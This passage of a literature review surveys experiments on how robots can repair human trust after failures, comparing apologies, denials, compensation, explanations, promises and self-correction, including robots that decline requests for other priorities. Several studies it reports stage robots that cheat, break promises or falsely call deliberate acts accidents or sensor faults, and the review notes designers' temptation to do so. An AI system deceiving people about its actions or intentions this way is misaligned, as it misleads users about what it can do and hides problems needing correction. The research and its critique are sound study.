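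The ratings are also limited because players never saw the robot in action. One participant found it "mildly annoying" to rate the intentions of something programmed for a task. The stakes were low, and Nagy paid everyone the team bonus in the end, whatever their score.

### Free drinks and vouchers

Service businesses have long used refunds, replacements and discounts to make up for mistakes. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010), in *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, tested whether the same approach works for robots. Their 317 participants watched a 30-second video of one of two delivery robots and then read a short illustrated story. In the story, Chris, who has injured a knee, asks the robot for a can of Coke, but it comes back with a Sprite. When Chris points this out, the robot gives one of four replies:

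- No recovery: "OK."
- Apology: "I thought this was Coke. I apologize for bringing the wrong one."
- Compensation: it thought this was Coke, and Chris can have the drink for free.
- Options: it thought this was Coke, and it can go back and try again, or Chris can show it a picture of the right can.

When the robot brought the wrong drink and made no attempt at recovery, participants rated the service at 2.32 out of 5, compared with 4.64 when it brought the right one. Their estimate of how willing Chris would be to use the service again was also lower, at 2.58 compared with 4.61.

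The recovery messages reduced the damage, but which worked best depended on what people wanted from a service. Before reading the story, participants had answered nine questions about restaurants and other food services. Those who valued a good relationship with their waiter responded best to the apology, while those who cared more about efficiency and control responded best to the compensation. Nagy suggests that players of the coin game may also have seen their robot in this utilitarian way. That seems plausible for a game about points and money, but Nagy did not measure it.

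Lee and colleagues' comparison between recovery and no recovery has a flaw. All three recovery messages included a brief explanation, "I thought this was Coke", whereas the robot that attempted no recovery said only "OK." Some of the benefit may therefore come from explaining the mistake. "OK" is also an odd reply to a complaint and may annoy people more than silence would.

The robot's offer to go back for the right can comes closest to correction, but the story ends before the robot acts, so Chris never gets a Coke. The free drink differs from Pepper's compensation because Chris already has it, even though it is the wrong drink. Participants also judged how satisfied someone else would be, which is easier to do calmly than judging one's own satisfaction while thirsty.

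More recent evidence also favours compensation. Rosen Research Review's *When Robots Say Sorry* (2026) summarises a study of customers who had used service robots in settings from hotel check-ins to airport kiosks. Their intentions towards the business were most favourable when the robot initiated the repair and offered something tangible, such as a discount or voucher. Customers saw these offers as fair, which fits the theory that compensation works by restoring fairness. Unlike Pepper's offers, which depended on a robot that kept failing, a voucher keeps its value whatever the robot does next. The study measured customers' intentions, and a discount can bring people back without changing how much they trust the robot.

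### Explanations and promises in the warehouse

Esterwood and Robert's warehouse experiment tested promises but not compensation. Its 164 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some worked with a humanoid robot that looked like Pepper and others with an industrial robot arm. After all ten boxes, they rated the robot's ability, integrity and benevolence, meaning its concern for the person. Ability corresponds to performance trust, while integrity and benevolence correspond to moral trust.

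Ratings of ability did not differ reliably between the four responses. This makes sense, because everyone had watched the robot make the same three mistakes. The messages did affect the other two ratings:

- Explanation led to the highest integrity ratings, reliably ahead of denial.
- Promise led to the highest benevolence ratings, reliably ahead of explanation and denial. It also beat apology on integrity.
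- Apology beat denial on benevolence. It was also ahead on ability and integrity, but not reliably.

Denial did worse here than in Nagy's game, possibly because people could check it against the number on the box. In Nagy's game, Pepper blamed a broken game, which players could find plausible.

Explanation, by contrast, did better in the warehouse than in Nagy's game. The warehouse robot admitted its mistake without revealing a persistent fault or a selfish motive, while Pepper's explanations revealed one or the other. The two results are compatible if people respond to what they learn about the robot from an explanation, and they give little reason to rank explanation in general above or below the other responses.

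The robot's appearance seemed to change which message worked best. The humanoid's integrity ratings were highest when it explained and lowest when it promised, while the robot arm's were highest when it promised. This interaction was significant overall (p = .014), but none of the individual comparisons was. The pattern also conflicts with Cominelli and colleagues' trust game, in which promises seemed to help only when people saw their partner as human-like. Esterwood and Robert had between 19 and 24 people in each group and called their results preliminary, so the effect of appearance needs to be tested in a larger study before designers rely on it.

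### Blaming the robot or something else

An apology can accept the blame ("I'm sorry, I misread the label") or put it elsewhere ("I'm sorry, the label was smudged"). In *But You Shouldn't Blame Me*, Zhang and Kyong Lee (2025) compared these two kinds of apology with denial and with no repair in the United States and South Korea. They used three kinds of technical failure, which they called logic, semantic and syntax failures.

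The American sample, which came from an experiment reported in a thesis by Zhang (2021), had 330 people and 743 responses. The Korean sample had 368 people and 1,027 responses. With 698 people in total, the study is much larger than Nagy's or the warehouse experiment. Its results also depend less on the details of a single mistake, because each person could judge more than one failure.

All three kinds of failure did more harm among Korean participants, who also judged the causes less charitably. Zhang and Kyong Lee had not expected this. The repair messages had broadly similar effects in the two countries, and the main differences appeared after syntax failures. After these failures, Korean participants responded significantly better to an apology in which the robot blamed itself than to a denial, which matches Korean norms about how people should repair trust.

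Apologies that blamed something else did not work better among Koreans than among Americans, although studies of trust between people had suggested they would. Culture may therefore affect how people react to a robot's failure more than it affects which response works best.

The study also measured how people explained the failures. Trust was higher when they thought the robot could control the cause, and also when they thought others could. Zhang and Kyong Lee describe this as a challenge for designers. A robot that takes all the blame may suggest that it can do better next time, but also that nobody else can prevent the failure. An apology that also told people how they could help, for instance by wiping the label, might convey both kinds of control, but the study's four messages did not include one.

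### Regret and explanation, apart and together

Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, tested regret and explanation, separately and together, with 66 people, most of them students. They ran the experiment in a laboratory rather than online. Participants played a computer game that resembled a first-person shooter, in which they had to get back to base camp quickly while a virtual robot partner advised them about danger. An experimenter in the next room secretly controlled the robot.

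At one point the robot failed to detect an approaching enemy. It then expressed regret, explained the failure, did both or did neither. Participants rated their trust before the failure, after it and after the message. Trust recovered significantly only if the message included regret, and it recovered more if the robot also explained the failure.

That result is some evidence against the idea that "sorry" adds little from a machine. But each group had only 14 to 18 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from explanation. The failure also exposed the participant to an enemy, which may make regret seem more appropriate than it would after a wrong box.

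The follow-up, *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022), was run online and combined the two parts of the apology. Participants watched videos of two house searches in which a small drone flew ahead and reported on each floor. On the second floor, it failed to warn them about a thief or a smoking bomb, neither of which did any harm. For half of the participants, the drone then blamed a camera fault and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger." For the others, it said nothing about the mistake. This design can test whether the full apology works better than silence, but it can't separate the effects of the two parts.

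Among 64 civilians, average trust on a six-point scale fell from 4.45 to 2.73 after the mistake and then rose to 3.29. The rise was 0.80 points with an apology and 0.34 points without one. The apology helped, but the drone also regained some trust when it stayed silent and made no further visible mistake. Without a silent group for comparison, the apology would have appeared to cause the whole 0.80-point rise.

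Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied silent recovery in a preregistered online experiment. Participants watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and then predicted whether it would succeed. The robot dropped things, froze, or chose the wrong object or destination. Some participants saw only the failure and others saw a success after it, but the robot never apologised or explained. Researchers can compare such predictions directly with how often a robot succeeds to measure whether trust is calibrated.

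In a parallel study of 65 soldiers, trust also recovered over time, but the drone's apology had no detectable extra effect (p = .174). Some soldiers said in a debriefing that soldiers often acknowledge a mistake with words like "I was wrong" but rarely say "I am sorry." A robot on a military team might therefore do better to admit the mistake plainly. However, a significant effect among civilians and a non-significant one among soldiers do not prove that the two groups respond differently to apologies. The samples also differed in other ways. For example, all the soldiers were men, compared with only about half of the civilians.

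Lee and colleagues' story and the drone study also tested a message given before the failure. In some versions of the story, the robot accepted the order but warned that it might be hard to tell Coke from other sodas. This warning made reactions to the wrong drink less negative. In one of the two house searches, the drone added a figure to its advice, for example that it was 70 percent certain that the way ahead was clear. Civilians trusted the two drones about equally before the mistake, but afterward their trust was 0.43 points higher in the drone that had stated its certainty. Soldiers also trusted that drone more overall, but the drop in their trust after the mistake was not reliably smaller. If the stated certainty is accurate, people can also use it to decide when to check for themselves, which an apology after the event does not allow.

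## Laboratory experiments with a robot in the room

In laboratory experiments, robots in the same room as their partners have cheated while the partners watched, or picked up a piece they had just dropped. These experiments show how people treat a robot that has wronged them, and have begun to test whether a robot can restore trust by correcting its mistake.

### Apology, denial and compensation face to face

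In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and de Graaf (2025) had people play collaborative games with Pepper, the humanoid robot that Nagy's players saw only as a picture. Pepper either played badly (a competence failure) or cheated (an integrity failure), then responded with an apology, a denial or compensation.

Cheating lowered moral trust more than playing badly did, while playing badly lowered performance trust more. Only the first difference had appeared in Nagy's online game. Watching a robot play badly may tell people more about its ability than reading that it found no coins.

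Denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation, regardless of the type of failure. Apology seems to have worked better here than in Nagy's game, perhaps because the Pepper robot in that game kept apologising for the same failure.

Mélot-Chesnel and de Graaf also measured dispositional trust, meaning how much a person tends to trust robots in general. It affected which response worked best on only one measure, willingness to work with the robot again. People with very high dispositional trust were far more willing to do so after an apology than after the other responses.

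Mélot-Chesnel and de Graaf suggest that robots should assess how trusting their partner is and respond accordingly. That seems premature, since the advice rests mainly on one outcome and on people at one end of the scale. It could also do harm, because people who already trust robots are the most likely to overtrust them, and an apology that brings them back to a robot that plays badly would not help them. The experiment also had no condition in which the robot stayed silent after an error, so it can't show whether an apology is more comfortable than no response.

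### A broken promise and a chance to retaliate

Sebo and colleagues gave participants a way to retaliate against a robot that broke its promise not to immobilise their spaceship in a game. The robot's exclamation made the act seem either accidental or deliberate. When the round ended, the robot either apologised or denied it, saying, "I didn't push the button to immobilize you."

In the next round (round 4), participants received their own power-up. The table shows how many used it to immobilise the robot.

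| How the robot framed its act | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 3 of 21 (14%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Deliberate | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Both the framing and the response had significant effects. Participants who heard the robot celebrate and then deny everything retaliated at least twice as often as any other group, although their difference from those who heard it celebrate and then apologise narrowly missed significance (p = .057).

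This result does not refute Kim and colleagues' theory, which favours denial only while guilt is in doubt. These participants had just heard the robot celebrate, so they had little reason to doubt its guilt. An experiment that left the robot's guilt uncertain would test the theory more fairly.

In the questionnaire at the end of the game, the people who had retaliated most did not report the least trust. On a seven-point trust scale, participants whose robot had blamed an accident averaged 3.54 after an apology and 2.73 after a denial. After a deliberate act, the apology group averaged 2.88 and the denial group scored slightly, but not significantly, higher. This pattern tends to support Kim and colleagues' result.

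Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was a gut reaction, whereas participants had time to reflect before they answered the questionnaire. The later power-ups support this, because by rounds 6 and 9 participants were no longer more likely to immobilise a robot that had acted deliberately than one that had blamed an accident. Measuring only trust at the end of the experiment would not have detected the retaliation.

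Participants also rated how far they agreed that the robot had lied to them. After a deliberate act, agreement averaged 6.50 out of 7 in the apology group and 5.05 in the denial group. The apology confirmed the lie, since it included the words "I promised I wouldn't, and I did", but participants who heard it retaliated half as often as those who heard the denial.

Some participants had answered the robot's promise with one of their own, such as "ok, I won't immobilize you either". Although the robot broke its promise, 90 percent of the 20 who said afterwards that they had promised never immobilised it, compared with 52 percent of the other 62. Those who had promised also trusted the robot more. They may already have been more trusting people, which would fit Mélot-Chesnel and de Graaf's finding that some people are more willing than others to keep working with a robot that has apologised.

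When the robot immobilised a participant, calling it an accident roughly halved retaliation, from 45 to 21 percent, even though the robot was programmed to do it in both versions. Designers could therefore be tempted to pass off every unwelcome act as a slip. Sebo and colleagues warn against this kind of deception because it misleads people about what a robot can do and is trying to do. In a real goal mismatch, it would also hide the problem that needs fixing.

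### Admitting a failure and fixing it

Neither of these experiments included a robot that stayed silent. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) did include one, though they studied only competence failures. Their 54 participants each solved six tangram puzzles, which involve fitting seven flat pieces into an outline, with a one-armed robot. The robot placed four of the pieces and the participant placed three. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot failed in one of three ways:

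- Freezing: it stopped for 15 seconds while holding a piece, then carried on.
- Planning: it put a triangle where the parallelogram belonged.
- Grasping: it did not close its gripper fully, picked up nothing and moved as if it were holding the piece.

Each participant experienced three responses, one after each failure. The researchers describe these responses as levels of awareness, but the robot followed a script and did not detect anything.

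| Response | What the robot said | Who fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| No awareness | Nothing | The participant, if they noticed it |
| Partial awareness | "Something might have gone wrong with me", with an apology for any trouble and a request to make any fixes needed | The participant |
| Full awareness, freezing | It had frozen for a few seconds because of "some technical issues", with an apology | Nobody, since nothing needed fixing |
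| Full awareness, planning | It had made a wrong decision and put the piece in the wrong place, with an apology | The robot |
| Full awareness, grasping | It had not fully closed its gripper, with an apology | The robot |

Participants rated their performance trust in the robot on four items from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT). This trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which went smoothly, and 5.69 after the first failure. After grasping and planning failures, trust was significantly higher when the robot showed partial or full awareness than when it said nothing. After a freeze, the robot's response made no reliable difference to trust.

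Full awareness did not produce significantly more trust than partial awareness after either grasping failures (p = .15) or planning failures (p = .49). However, the design cannot isolate the effect of correction, because the conditions differed in several ways. Unlike the silent robot, the partially aware robot admitted the failure, apologized and asked for help. The fully aware robot also gave a specific explanation and, where possible, corrected the mistake, but it did not ask for help. The correction may have raised trust while the confession to "a wrong decision" lowered it. Separating these effects would require one condition in which the robot corrects its mistake without comment and another in which it explains the mistake but does not correct it.

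Participants' expectations may also have narrowed the gap between partial and full awareness. They knew from the start that the robot would try to correct any failure it fully detected, so a robot that was unsure and asked for help was behaving as expected. The sample was also too small to detect a modest difference, since 54 people with three failures each provide only about 18 cases for each combination of failure and response.

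Participants' comments suggest that much of the benefit came from knowing what to do next. When the robot said nothing, one participant felt "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". Another saw the misplaced triangle and concluded, "I was analysing the puzzle wrong." Silence can therefore damage the joint work as well as trust, because the robot's partner may start to correct the wrong thing, which even a vague admission of the error prevents.

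Participants disagreed about the robot's request for help. One was willing to help and felt more sympathetic towards the robot, while others thought it should have fixed its own mistake. Several admired the robot for correcting itself, and one said it seemed more reliable afterwards. These comments suggest that self-correction had a benefit that did not show up reliably in the trust ratings.

Unlike the other failures, the freeze left nothing to repair, and some participants took it for processing time. None of the differences between responses to a freeze was significant (all p > .18), although Tabatabaei and colleagues say in their discussion that admitting to the freeze lowered trust. Announcing a fault nobody had noticed could plausibly do harm, but their results don't establish that it does.

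The study's abstract also overstates the effect of repeating a failure. Of the 54 participants, 18 saw the same failure three times and 36 saw three different ones. The abstract reports that trust and perceived intelligence both fell less when the same failure was repeated, but the difference in trust was not significant (p = .36). Participants rated the robot as less intelligent after a second failure of a new kind than after a repeat of the first, but that difference had disappeared by the third failure. The severity of the previous failure did affect trust, which fell further when that failure had been mild, perhaps because people were then less prepared for another.

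### Correction as a repair in itself

Lane, Esterwood and colleagues (2024) tested correction more directly, with a robot that made repeated errors. According to Tabatabaei and colleagues, robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission restored trust better than robots that waited for approval or did not react. The comparison with waiting is more interesting because both robots were ready to correct the mistake. Having to approve an obvious correction gives the person extra work and may also suggest that the robot is unsure what went wrong.

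*Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes* (2021), an online study, also found higher trust after a correction. People rated their trust in a robot before and after it corrected its actions with human guidance. In all four scenarios, typical ratings rose from distrust or complete distrust to trust, though average ratings stayed below the level the researchers had set as the starting point. The scenarios showed only successful corrections, but the system avoided failure about 67 percent of the time. People who had also seen the unsuccessful attempts would probably, and rightly, have trusted it less.

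Correcting a mistake is fairly simple when everyone agrees on the goal, as in the tangram task, where each piece has one right place. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied what they call "automated repair", in which a robot that cannot do what someone asked chooses something else to do instead. Their main study was online, but it is one of the few to examine imperfect corrections, and its scenarios are closer to goal mismatch than anything in the tangram task.

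Each of the 162 participants read one of six household stories in four versions. In one version, the robot did nothing and gave no explanation. In the other three, it carried out its alternative and gave a different explanation each time: a general description of the conflict, the reason for the conflict, and the reasons for both the conflict and the robot's choice.

Participants trusted the robot more when it acted and explained than when it did nothing. But the online study never had the robot act without explaining, so it can't show how much the action contributed. Participants called the robot's action appropriate in 48 percent of responses when it gave only a general description of the conflict, 68 percent when it gave the reason for the conflict, and 77 percent when it also justified its choice. The fuller explanations also led to more trust.

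The comparison with doing nothing may also make the alternative action look better than it would on its own. Every participant read all four versions, so they could compare the inactive robot with the ones that had tried to help. One participant wrote, "At least this time it tried." A person who encountered only one of these robots might be less impressed by an attempt that didn't meet their need.

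People's judgments of the robot's choice also varied widely between stories. The table shows the share of people who found the robot's alternative inappropriate in five of the six stories.

| Request | Obstacle | What the robot did instead | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a drink | The person did not say which | Chose one based on the person's habits | 18% |
| Put the groceries on the kitchen counter | Someone else had told it not to use the counter | Put them on the kitchen table | 11% |
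| Walk the dogs | It was physically unable to | Opened the back door to let them out | 65% |
| Clean the kitchen table | Someone else was using the table | Cleaned the counter, based on the person's routine | 37% |
| Fill a vase with flowers from the garden | It could not get outside | Took flowers from another vase | 52% |

Participants worried that the dogs would escape and that an open door would let in intruders. Some found it "creepy" that the robot knew their routine. The correction involving the flowers created a new task by leaving participants with an empty vase to fill. In each case, the robot satisfied part of the request but missed something else the person cared about. A robot that measured its success by whether the dogs had gone outside would not have detected the problem.

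Lee, Praveena and Mutlu followed this up in person with 24 people, who saw similar stories and could question a physical robot about what it had done. This time, one version had the robot act without explaining, but the researchers interviewed people about what they wanted and did not measure the effect on trust. Of the eight participants who saw stories about safety, seven considered the risks severe and five thought the robot should avoid acting on its own in such cases. One said, "I just want the robot to stop before something bad happens."

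That seems to conflict with Lane and colleagues' finding that robots should correct mistakes without asking. The difference is probably in how much information the robot has about what the person wants. A robot that has dropped a block can safely assume that its partner still wants the block moved, but when it cannot walk the dogs, it has to guess what the person would accept instead, and a wrong guess could be worse than doing nothing. Asking first takes a little time but lets the person correct the goal. To choose between the two approaches, a robot must first identify which kind of problem it has, and researchers have built systems that do this by finding the cause of a mismatch.

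### How much trust comes back without a repair?

People may also regain trust in a robot that succeeds at its next task without apologizing or explaining its failure. Violette and colleagues tested this in an online video experiment where participants bet money on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss. Successful attempts restored the robot's perceived reliability after a failure. A success straight after a failure had the same effect as a success with no failure before it.

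Trust can recover while a robot keeps making mistakes. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people gave three sets of ratings to a robot designed to help with bathing. Their ratings of its reliability and competence fell when it began to make errors, then rose almost to the starting level by the third rating, although the errors continued. The cause isn't clear. People may have decided that the errors were harmless or got used to them.

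The possibility of such a recovery makes the next experiment harder to interpret. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested an apology that combined speech with a facial expression, using a four-legged robot with an arm, a speaker and a small screen for a face. In one task, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall the participant was building. In the other, it went to count the bricks in a storage area and reported the number. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

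The 30 participants, all students, rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage:

| Stage | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Average trust was 65.3 before the first task, when participants had only read about the robot. After the robot apologized, participants regained 44 percent of the trust lost in the fetching task and 38 percent of the trust lost in the counting task. Every participant received the apology, so it is unknown how much trust would have returned without it. Participants gave the later rating before the robot had succeeded again, so a new success cannot explain the recovery, but time or repeated questioning might. The study also can't separate the effects of the robot's sad face, its apology and its request for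 another chance.

The individual items on the questionnaire are more informative than the total. Naderi and colleagues grouped them into warmth, competence and autonomy. After the fetching failure, warmth fell to the mid-60s and competence to the low 50s. After the apology, warmth rose to the high 70s, above its level before the task, while competence reached only the low 60s. Participants thought the robot was more pleasant than before the task, but they still doubted that it could do the job. This was sensible, because the apology contained no new information about its ability. In the counting task, warmth recovered only partly.

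A single trust score would not have shown this difference, which may matter for reliance. After the fetching task, 90 percent of participants were willing to give the robot a similar job again, compared with 63 percent after the counting task. By then most of them had seen the robot fail and apologise twice, so the second apology may have been less convincing, or they may have found a wrong number harder to forgive than a missing brick.

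Naderi and colleagues also compared the five participants whose attitudes towards robots were most favourable with the five whose attitudes were least favourable. The apology did little to restore trust in the first group, where it had fallen only slightly. In the second group, trust fell further after the first apology. These results partly agree with Mélot-Chesnel and de Graaf, who found that apology suited people already disposed to trust robots. In their study, however, very trusting people did respond to it. With five people in each group, one or two unusual participants could have produced the whole pattern.

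### The same mistake from a person and a robot

A robot may start with less trust than a human teammate would, even if it later regains all the trust it loses. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Guo, 2026), participants built structures from blocks while a teammate gave them instructions. The teammate was either a humanoid robot or a person working for the experimenter. In the second round, the teammate's mistake led the participant to build the wrong structure. The teammate then apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better.

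Participants in Guo's experiment began with less trust in the robot than in the human, but their trust in the human fell more sharply after a mistake. After the repair, only trust in the robot returned to its starting level. Guo had expected the robot's mistake to do more damage, because people tend to hold machines to a higher standard. The result is evidence against the idea that people learn more about ability from one error by a robot than from one by a person. Ratings of competence fell and recovered in much the same way for both teammates, so the larger loss of trust in the human probably had more to do with goodwill or willingness to rely on them.

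The robot regained all the trust it had lost, but it had less to regain, and returning to its starting level restored only the modest trust that people give an unfamiliar robot. The next round also went correctly, so the apology, explanation and promise may not account for all of the recovery.

Participants came to see the robot as more benevolent over time, which narrowed its initial disadvantage relative to the human. Their willingness to rely on the robot also recovered, but only to its starting level, and by the end their preference for relying on the human had grown again.

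## Simulated missions in which the robot has other priorities

Guo's robot gave a wrong instruction, so it could truthfully say that it had made a mistake. A robot that declines a request because it has more urgent work cannot truthfully say this, because it declined on purpose. It could truthfully say "I chose not to," but that would tell the person that something else took priority over their request and that the robot may make the same choice again.

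A promise that "it won't happen again" is also a poor repair in these missions. It makes sense after an error such as bringing the wrong box, but a robot that leaves a fire to rescue someone ought to do the same next time. That robot can still explain its choice, and experiments on this kind of mismatch have mainly tested explanations.

Most experimenters would class such a refusal as an integrity failure, but they usually stage integrity failures by making the robot greedy or dishonest, like Nagy's robot that kept its coins. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust violations due to error or choice*, object that greed does not drive robots. They think a robot whose designers put the team's goal above one member's safety is more realistic. Researchers cannot safely send participants into a minefield or a burning building, so they study such cases in simulated missions.

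A robot could try to avoid the awkwardness of refusing by saying "I can't" instead of "I won't", and sometimes both are true. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, showed 97 people videos in which someone told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The act was both wrong and difficult for the robot, and participants picked the refusal they preferred. In 258 of 291 choices, they picked one that called the act wrong, and in about half of those the robot also mentioned its inability. They picked a refusal that mentioned only inability 13 times. These participants were watching someone else make a harmful request, and people whose own reasonable request is refused may feel differently.

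### A robot that is busy elsewhere

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a reasonable request. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people searched an unfamiliar area with two rovers. When a robot did not help at a critical moment, participants doubted its willingness to help as well as its ability.

In the new study, 38 people played a firefighting computer game for about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Between these shared fires, the robot searched the building by itself, sometimes out of view. Halfway through, it did not come to a shared fire for 30 seconds because it was helping someone evacuate, which the player could not see. Half of the players read only "I'm busy." The others read that the robot could not come because it had to help someone evacuate first. The rest of the game was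 the same for both groups.

Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game. The table shows the average ratings at the three most important points.

| Moment | "I'm busy" | Evacuation reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| Last rating in the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust at first fell only slightly less among players who had read the reason (3.2 points) than among those who had not (3.9 points). Players who had read the reason later regained nearly all of their lost trust, while the others regained about half. By the last rating, the gap between the groups was significant (p = .026), although each group had only 19 people.

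Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a rejection before they weigh the reason for it. That would fit Sebo and colleagues' game, where the urge to retaliate faded over later rounds. But players also had better evidence by then. When they gave the low rating, they had an unfinished fire and a claim they could not check. The robot then came back and kept helping, which was consistent with having a good reason for a short absence.

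The two messages differ in more than the reason. "I'm busy" is curt, and some players may have resented the tone. The longer message also included the word "first", which implied that the robot would come afterwards. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from the robot doing what it had implied it would do. Comparing the longer message with a polite one that promised help in half a minute but gave no reason would have shown how much mentioning the evacuation mattered.

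The robot also had an unusually good reason for the delay. Few people would object to a robot that saves a life before it puts out a fire, and the player waited only 30 seconds. The result is weak evidence of how people would react to a robot that leaves its partner waiting while it recharges or tidies up.

A longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives weaker support. Average trust fell from 70.6 to 64.2 among players who had read "I'm busy" and from 72.2 to 66.4 among those who had read the reason. Only the first fall was significant, but the two were almost the same size. Webb and colleagues also compared the before and after scores with a test meant for two separate groups, which tends to miss real changes within one group. The answers to two single items are more suggestive. Ratings of the robot's integrity and of its acting as part of the team rose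 among players who had read the reason and fell among the others.

People with more negative personal attitudes towards robots reported less trust after the game (r = -.38), but not before it. This resembles Naderi and colleagues' finding that an apology did not help the participants who liked robots least. However, this correlation was the only significant one of eight, so it could easily be due to chance.

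The robot behaved identically in both groups, yet one group ended up trusting it 1.7 points more. It isn't obvious which group's trust was better calibrated. The robot was reliable except when someone needed rescuing, and players who had read the reason were better placed to know that, but a single trust rating can't show whether they did. The game also can't show whether they would have relied on the robot less, because they had to call it for the shared fires whatever they thought of it.

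### A guide that takes a risk with its partner's safety

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues directly compared a choice with an error. In their study, 44 students each carried out two military scouting missions in a computer game. A guide walked ahead and steered them around hidden explosives. The guide was a four-legged robot for half of the students and a human soldier for the other half. An experimenter in the next room controlled both.

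In each mission, an explosive went off a few metres in front of the participant without doing any harm. The guide then gave one of two explanations:

- Error: it had failed to advise the participant correctly, because "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive."
- Choice: "I advised you to take the quickest route because we had to keep moving."

In both versions, the guide acknowledged that it had exposed the participant to danger. Each participant heard one explanation per mission, and the order varied. Participants rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity on five-point scales before the explosion, after it and after the explanation. They gave the last rating before learning whether the guide's next piece of advice was good, so a new success cannot explain any recovery.

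| Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The ratings in the two kinds of mission were nearly identical after the explosion but before the explanation. When the guide blamed its sensor, ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all rose significantly, the last two almost to their starting levels. When it said that it had chosen the quick route, its ability rating rose, its integrity rating stayed the same, and its benevolence rating fell by another half a point. Participants also found the guide that had chosen the risk less likeable.

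No mission had a silent guide, so some of the recovery after the error explanation may be due to the passing of time. This does not affect the comparison between the explanations, which left benevolence scores more than a point apart.

Choosing to take a calculated risk did not protect the guide's reputation for ability better than making an error did. The researchers had expected it to, since taking such a risk does not show incompetence. The guide's reputation for ability recovered after it admitted to a weak sensor, although they had expected the admission to help little. Some participants seem to have separated the guide from its equipment. One wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." The words "I failed" may also have worked like an apology.

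Whatever the cause, that recovery is hard to justify. A guide whose sensor is too weak to find explosives will probably miss the next one too, so its partner should trust it less on the rest of the route. The fall in perceived benevolence after the choice was more reasonable, because participants had learned that the guide would put speed before their safety. The sensor explanation may therefore have restored more trust but left that trust less well calibrated. Its success also gives designers a reason to pass off a deliberate risk as a sensor fault.

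People reacted to the robot much as they did to the human soldier. This was surprising because earlier studies had suggested that people judge humans by intentions and machines by results. Here, they seemed to judge both by intentions. But with 22 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Both guides were also animated figures that gave similar one-way audio messages, and even the human scored only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness.

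Participants' willingness to take the guide on another mission did not differ significantly between the explanations. For the robot guide, mean willingness was 3.2 after the error and 2.5 after the choice, so a larger study might well find an effect. The game did not test reliance, because participants had to stay close to the guide and could not refuse its advice.

### Blaming the robot's motives, its ability or something else

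*Effects of Explanations by Robots on Trust Repair in Human-Robot Collaborations* (Bai and Chen, 2024) describes a navigation task in which a robot deviated from a person's directions. The robot then either blamed a failure of integrity, a failure of ability or an outside cause, or gave no explanation. According to Webb and colleagues' summary, the outside-cause explanation repaired trust best and the integrity explanation worked worst.

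This ranking agrees with the minefield result, where an explanation that cited a weak sensor did better than one that cited a choice. An outside cause, such as a blocked road that forces a detour, may help because it implies that the robot is still trying to go where the person told it to go. An explanation that cites integrity implies that the robot could have followed the person's directions and decided not to.

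The evacuation message in the firefighting game combines the two. The robot had decided not to come, but because of external circumstances it had not caused. A player could read the message as an admission of disloyalty or as news about the building. The later ratings suggest that most came to read it as news.

### Do explanations work by revealing a shared goal?

An explanation may restore trust when it reveals a goal the person shares, which would reconcile these results. Players in the firefighting game presumably wanted people to get out alive. A person who gives a robot directions wants to reach the destination, and a robot that has met a roadblock has the same goal.

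The minefield mission doesn't fit this simple version. The researchers had told participants to inspect the area as thoroughly and quickly as possible, so they shared the guide's goal of speed. But they probably didn't rank speed above their own safety, as the guide did. A better version of the idea is that people need to agree with the robot's priorities in that situation. If so, soldiers, whose training may put the mission first, would mind the guide's choice less than students did. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues raise this possibility, and it would be fairly easy to check.

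Other differences between the missions could also explain the results. The evacuation delayed the player by half a minute and benefited someone in danger, whereas the quick route put the participant in danger. People may resent a choice that leaves them worse off even when they agree with it. The two explanations also lead to different expectations, because an evacuation is rare and temporary, while a guide in a hurry may take the same risk repeatedly. Explanations seemed to work by shaping such expectations in Nagy's game and in the warehouse.

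An experiment could separate these accounts by keeping the firefighting game and changing the reason for the delay. The robot would always stay away for 30 seconds and then return. Some players would read that it was helping someone to evacuate, others that it was saving computer equipment, and others that a blocked corridor was holding it up. A fourth group would get no reason, only a polite message that the robot would be there in 30 seconds. Before the game, players would rank lives, equipment and their own safety, so that the researchers would not have to assume which priorities the players shared with the robot. For half of each group the delay would only take up time, and for the other half it would also injure the player's character.

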